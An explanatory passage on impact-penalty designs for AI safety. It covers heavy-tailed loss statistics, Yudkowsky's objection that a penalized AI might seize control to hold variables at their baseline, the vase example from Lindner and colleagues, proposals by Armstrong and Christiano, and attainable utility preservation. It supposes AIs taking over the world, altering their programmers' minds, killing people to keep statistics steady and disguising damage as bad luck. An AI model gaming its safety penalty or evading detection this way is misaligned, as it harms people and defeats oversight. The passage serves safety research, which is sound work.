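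Under this pattern, the chance that an earthquake releases more than an energy E falls as E^(−2/3), which is so slow that the average energy per earthquake doesn't settle as more data is collected. With a hundred times as many earthquakes, the average is typically about ten times larger. The pattern can't hold at arbitrarily high energies, because the size of the Earth's faults limits how large an earthquake can be. But the largest earthquakes are so rare that even a century of records contains only a few.

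Predicting individual earthquakes would not easily solve this problem. AI Impacts suggests that the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle might be chaotic, but only over 100,000 years or more. On human timescales, earthquakes are hard to predict because nobody can measure the inside of a fault well enough, and because rocks break much faster than the mantle moves.

Losses from storms can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose that each time the loss doubles, storms at least that damaging become 2.8 times rarer. The average loss then exists, but the error in estimating it shrinks as one over the cube root of the number of storms instead of the square root. Making the estimate ten times more precise therefore takes a thousand times as many storms, instead of a hundred times as many. An AI that weakened a city's flood defences could cause enormous losses that still looked like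 one unlucky year.

Counting events is one way to avoid this. If a region normally has 1,000 earthquakes a year above some magnitude and they occur independently, the count typically varies by only about 3%, although aftershocks would make it vary more. But a catastrophe adds no more to the count than a minor event does, even though catastrophes are what the penalty is most meant to prevent. A better option is to compare the predicted probability of a very large loss with and without the AI. If weaker flood defences raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, confirming the change could take centuries of records, but the predictions differ immediately.

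### An AI that holds the variables still

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, objected that an AI with this kind of penalty might seize control of the world to keep its impact low. It could use advanced machines to force the chosen variables back to their baseline values if its actions disturbed them. Arbital lists similar possibilities. An AI might build a weather-control system so that its later actions no longer disturb the weather, or alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing. After curing cancer, it might kill enough people to keep the death rate the same.

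This danger is greatest when the penalty measures actual differences, because the AI then has a reason to cancel every accidental effect. If the penalty compares predictions instead, accidental effects don't increase it, so the AI has no reason to cancel them.

Holding a variable steady would also change its predicted distribution. If yearly temperature has a natural spread of 0.1 degrees, it has a 38% chance of falling in a 0.1-degree band around its average. An AI that used its control of the climate to keep the temperature always inside that band would raise the chance by 62 percentage points, to 100%. To avoid the penalty, it would have to imitate natural variation as well. A sufficiently powerful AI might manage this, but it would have to do so for every variable at once.

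The AI can still cancel foreseeable effects, as in the cancer example. Lindner and colleagues give a simpler case in which an AI earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, then puts the vase back to return to the baseline. Starting the comparison from the previous moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to undo unnecessary damage, such as by closing a door that the AI left open to the wind. They conclude that no existing baseline prevents the first behaviour while allowing the second.

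Other replies would penalize the takeover itself heavily enough to deter it. Armstrong proposed basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any time, so that the AI couldn't cancel the penalty for seizing control by restoring the variables later. Christiano pointed out that if the task score can never exceed 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with a penalty above 1. Designers would then only need to ensure that any takeover carries a penalty of at least 1 and that some useful plans score more than their penalty.

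A different approach, called attainable utility preservation, measures what the AI is able to do instead of the state of the world. Lindner and colleagues give a general formula for measures of this type, which in this case becomes

d = (1/N) × Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|

The sum covers N goals, and V is how well the AI could achieve each goal from its actual state, s′, or from the baseline state, s. Seizing control of the weather would make many goals easier to achieve, so it would raise the penalty even if the temperature stayed the same. A different arrangement of clouds would usually change V very little. But designers still have to choose the goals, and Lindner and colleagues argue that designers can't avoid judging which changes are valuable.

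Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values it wanted. They intend the penalty to stop the AI before it starts making sweeping changes, so the variables also need to respond quickly. A takeover might affect electricity use or shipping within days, but it could take years to change the global temperature.
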